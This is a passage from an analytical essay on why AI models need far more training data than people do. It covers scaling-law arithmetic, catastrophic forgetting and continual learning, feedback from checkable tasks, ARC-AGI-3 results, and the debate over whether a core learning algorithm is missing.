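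2. By adulthood this comes to about 200 million words. That takes 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years.
3. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is

10,000,000,000,000 / 200,000,000 = 50,000

The ratio is 500,000 for 100 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens are about 75,000 times a person's share. So a million is the top of the range, and for many models the ratio is ten or twenty times smaller, though still enormous.

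The ratio also compares one person with a system that has learned law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages. A model that had to learn only what one adult knows might need much less text.

A common reply is that evolution did part of the human learning in advance. Patel answers that the genome is too small for this. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, though its 3 billion letters take only about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. His rough estimate for a leading model is 5 trillion weights, which take 5,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on anything like a trained network, but it could have passed on a good learning algorithm, a helpful starting structure for the brain and a set of inborn goals, which all take far less space to describe. If so, the reply partly supports the view that AI lacks a better learning algorithm, since evolution may have found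 one.

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* strengthens the reply by including what people learn in childhood. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already understands roads, objects and other people's intentions. The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by turning meaningful objects into plain blocks and disguising ladders. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random when the researchers hid the main visual cues together. In a similar game, most of these changes barely affected a program that learned by curiosity, because it had never used such prior knowledge.

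The experiment is good evidence that people rely heavily on what they already know. But a pretrained model also starts with extensive knowledge, and it still needs a lot of data to learn each new skill. Patel points out that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

He also claims that a teenager has seen 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than self-driving cars needed, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. That looks high if the cars needed one billion miles, the low end of the available figures. At 30 miles an hour, one billion miles takes about 33 million hours, or 360 times the roughly 93,000 hours a teenager has been awake. Patel's range requires roughly 3 billion miles or more.

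Counting everything a person sees and hears changes the language comparison much more. Patel estimates that it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and lower the ratio to between about 100 and 20,000. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a child's sensory data may even match or exceed a leading model's training data. But people who are blind or deaf from birth receive far less sensory data and are just as intelligent as everyone else, so most of it can't be essential, though it may help.

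Could larger networks close the gap? Patel uses the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study to argue that they could not:

loss = E + A / (weights)^0.34 + B / (tokens)^0.28

E is the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. The second term comes from the network's limited size and the third from its limited data. When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the size term is 0.28 / 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The amount of text could then shrink by a factor of

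1.82^(1 / 0.28) ≈ 8.5

which Patel rounds to 10. That is tiny beside a gap of 50,000. However, the formula describes one way of training, fitted to networks much smaller than a brain, and the developers were not trying to save data. It shows that making current models bigger is not enough, and leaves open how much a different training method would save.

Results from ARC-AGI-3 complicate the comparison because they concern what models learn after training. In August 2025, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubted that language models could learn new ideas efficiently from their prompts, reasoning that if they could, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. Models now solve these puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person. So a model that needed a vast amount of data to train can learn the rules of a small new game about as quickly as people can,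 if we count actions and ignore the computation between them.

Slow learning is also less of a problem for common tasks. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so Patel expects the training to be worthwhile for any common task. Slow learning is a much more serious problem for rare or changing tasks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a network could easily learn this. But the slides depend on how each laboratory prepares them, so the next laboratory would need another training set. Patel argues that people are useful because nobody has to build a training program for every small part of their job.

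### Learning on the job

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights when training ends. The model can still learn from its prompt, but it does not build up experience over months as an employee does. Continual learning would let it keep learning after training without losing its earlier skills.

Continuing the gradient training with new data is an obvious approach, but it can erase old skills. Suppose a unit adds up two weighted inputs, and both weights are 1. In an old task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct output is 2, which the unit gets right. In a new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because its input is zero. The unit now outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new data alone can't change the second weight.

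Researchers have known for almost as long as they have used backpropagation that a neural network can forget old tasks as it learns new ones. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill while learning the second. In 2017 a DeepMind team made the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change. A single network could then learn ten Atari games in turn, although it did not play them as well as ten separate networks did.

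The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Pretraining mixes thousands of kinds of text from the start, which is a large part of why one language model can have so many skills. But this mixing is expensive to repeat every time a model learns from one customer or one week's work.

Patel takes the companies' spending as a sign of how serious the limitation is. He argued in 2025 that paying for special training in using a web browser or Excel would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. He expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He partly accepts the objection that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Teaching the model once works for Excel, but much less well for the habits of a particular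 office.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that better memory can partly substitute for changing a model's weights. Keeping its earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's best-paper prize with a related idea, which was to give a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Much of what looked like poor learning in these games was forgetting between moves. The games are small, though, and a job can involve years of experience that no one has written down.

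### Learning where answers can be checked

The uneven results also depend on the feedback available in training. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program has to separate good attempts from bad ones. Karpathy argues that what matters most about a task is whether someone can verify the result, more than whether anyone can specify how to do it. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* applies this to the contrast between programming, where software tests give clear answers, and writing or consulting, where there is no clear score to train on.

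Karpathy adds that some of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different products. People who laugh at a free voice assistant's mistakes are often using a much weaker model than professionals who pay for a coding agent.

This explanation overlaps heavily with the one about data. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, since the checker picks out good attempts for the model to learn from. A company with a reliable checker can therefore produce its own data to cover a task. Without one, it has to pay experts for examples or wait for results. It may take years, for instance, to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

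The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is expected under this explanation. A computer can run such games with little compute and can detect immediately when a player has won, so they suit reinforcement learning as well as the Atari games did in 2015. The near-perfect scores are therefore poor evidence that models will soon do equally well at designing evaluations or judging philosophical arguments.

Developers are trying to extend feedback to other kinds of work, for example by having another model grade the answers. Rumors in 2025 suggested that OpenAI had a universal verifier that would make reinforcement learning work in any field, but The Decoder's article, written when GPT-5.4 was current, reported that nothing concrete had emerged. Compute may also be a limit. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to match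 the gain from one GPT generation to the next. The estimate rests on a few published charts and predates the large gains of 2026.

Poor feedback can explain at most part of why AI systems are narrow, because scientists and managers become good at their work despite slow, vague and often misleading feedback. A lack of answer keys severely handicaps only a learner that needs millions of graded attempts.

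### Is a learning algorithm missing?

Steven Byrnes thinks people can learn from less data because the brain uses a different and much better core algorithm. In the discussion of *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he compares the two on the same data by imagining a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he reasons, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

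The essay's author disagrees about how much is missing, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an existing method that plans inside a learned model of its surroundings, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would be too big for a car's computer, which could explain why nobody has tried this, though Byrnes doesn't accept that explanation.

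Byrnes also says that brains, unlike language models, learn continually and plan with a model of the world, and that the circuits of the cortex do not resemble the layers of a Transformer. He guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system on a single consumer graphics card. According to the essay, however, most ways of closing the gap would probably take more compute than current systems use.

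Yann LeCun agrees with Byrnes that predicting text is not enough. He proposes systems that learn to predict the state of the world in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan. Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who compares paying experts for examples today to the expert systems of the 1980s, when companies paid experts to turn their knowledge into rules. Millidge takes this as a sign that the models still lack a critical core of learning.

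People who agree that something is missing draw opposite conclusions. The writer Yarrow Bouchard infers that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to fill the gap. Byrnes worries that a single discovery could fill it suddenly. Forethought expects AI systems to make that discovery themselves and thinks the resulting algorithm would carry over to ordinary work, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

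Jakub Pachocki sees much less need for a separate explanation of each strength and weakness. In his view, a single process, learning to predict a huge body of data, produces nearly all of a model's abilities, and later training and prompting mostly bring them out. He tracks the process by the average loss per token on OpenAI's internal code, which he calls log-perplexity, and links each level to what models could newly do:

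| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities, not yet known |

If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, reaching the forecast level would raise the typical probability of the correct token only from 47% to about 50%. This could still be a large share of the possible improvement, because some of the loss is impossible to remove, and nobody knows how much. If that part is 0.5, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the removable loss. If it is 0.7, the drop removed 71%. Pachocki therefore expects smaller and smaller drops in loss to bring larger and larger gains in ability.

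If a core algorithm is missing, models should continue to need separate data for each new skill and remain weak at work that takes months to learn, however well they predict text. If Pachocki is right, each substantial drop in loss should bring new abilities in many fields, including some that nobody trained for. His forecast would be easier to test if he named the abilities, because almost any surprising result near a loss of 0.70 could currently count as a success.

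Several results from 2026 support Pachocki's view. OpenAI's models improved at mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss fell below 0.8. The leading companies' models learned to handle games with unknown rules, which shows that current methods can succeed at some unfamiliar tasks. None of the companies has announced a replacement for gradient training on predictions and rewards.

However, there are reasons to doubt this case. GPT-5.6 Sol's mathematical ability did not carry over to easy puzzle games, which is odd if one general process produces both skills. OpenAI found that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long histories tripled its score, so the set-up was part of the problem. But even a tripled score would have been far below a person's. Step-by-step reasoning also improves models without lowering their loss, so prediction can't be the only process that matters. The companies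 do not publish their full methods, so outsiders cannot rule out that an important change to the algorithm contributed to the gains.

Pachocki and Byrnes also disagree less than they seem to, because Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining are possible as soon as 2027. A new algorithm that predicted the same text equally well from a thousandth of the data would fit his theory and supply much of what Byrnes thinks is missing. They would still disagree about whether prediction is the right goal for the algorithm.

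The failures on METR's judgment tasks fit Byrnes's view, because those tasks require people to use experience that no one has turned into training data. The failures fit the feedback explanation just as well, because a company has no cheap and reliable way to score a new evaluation or a philosophical argument during training.
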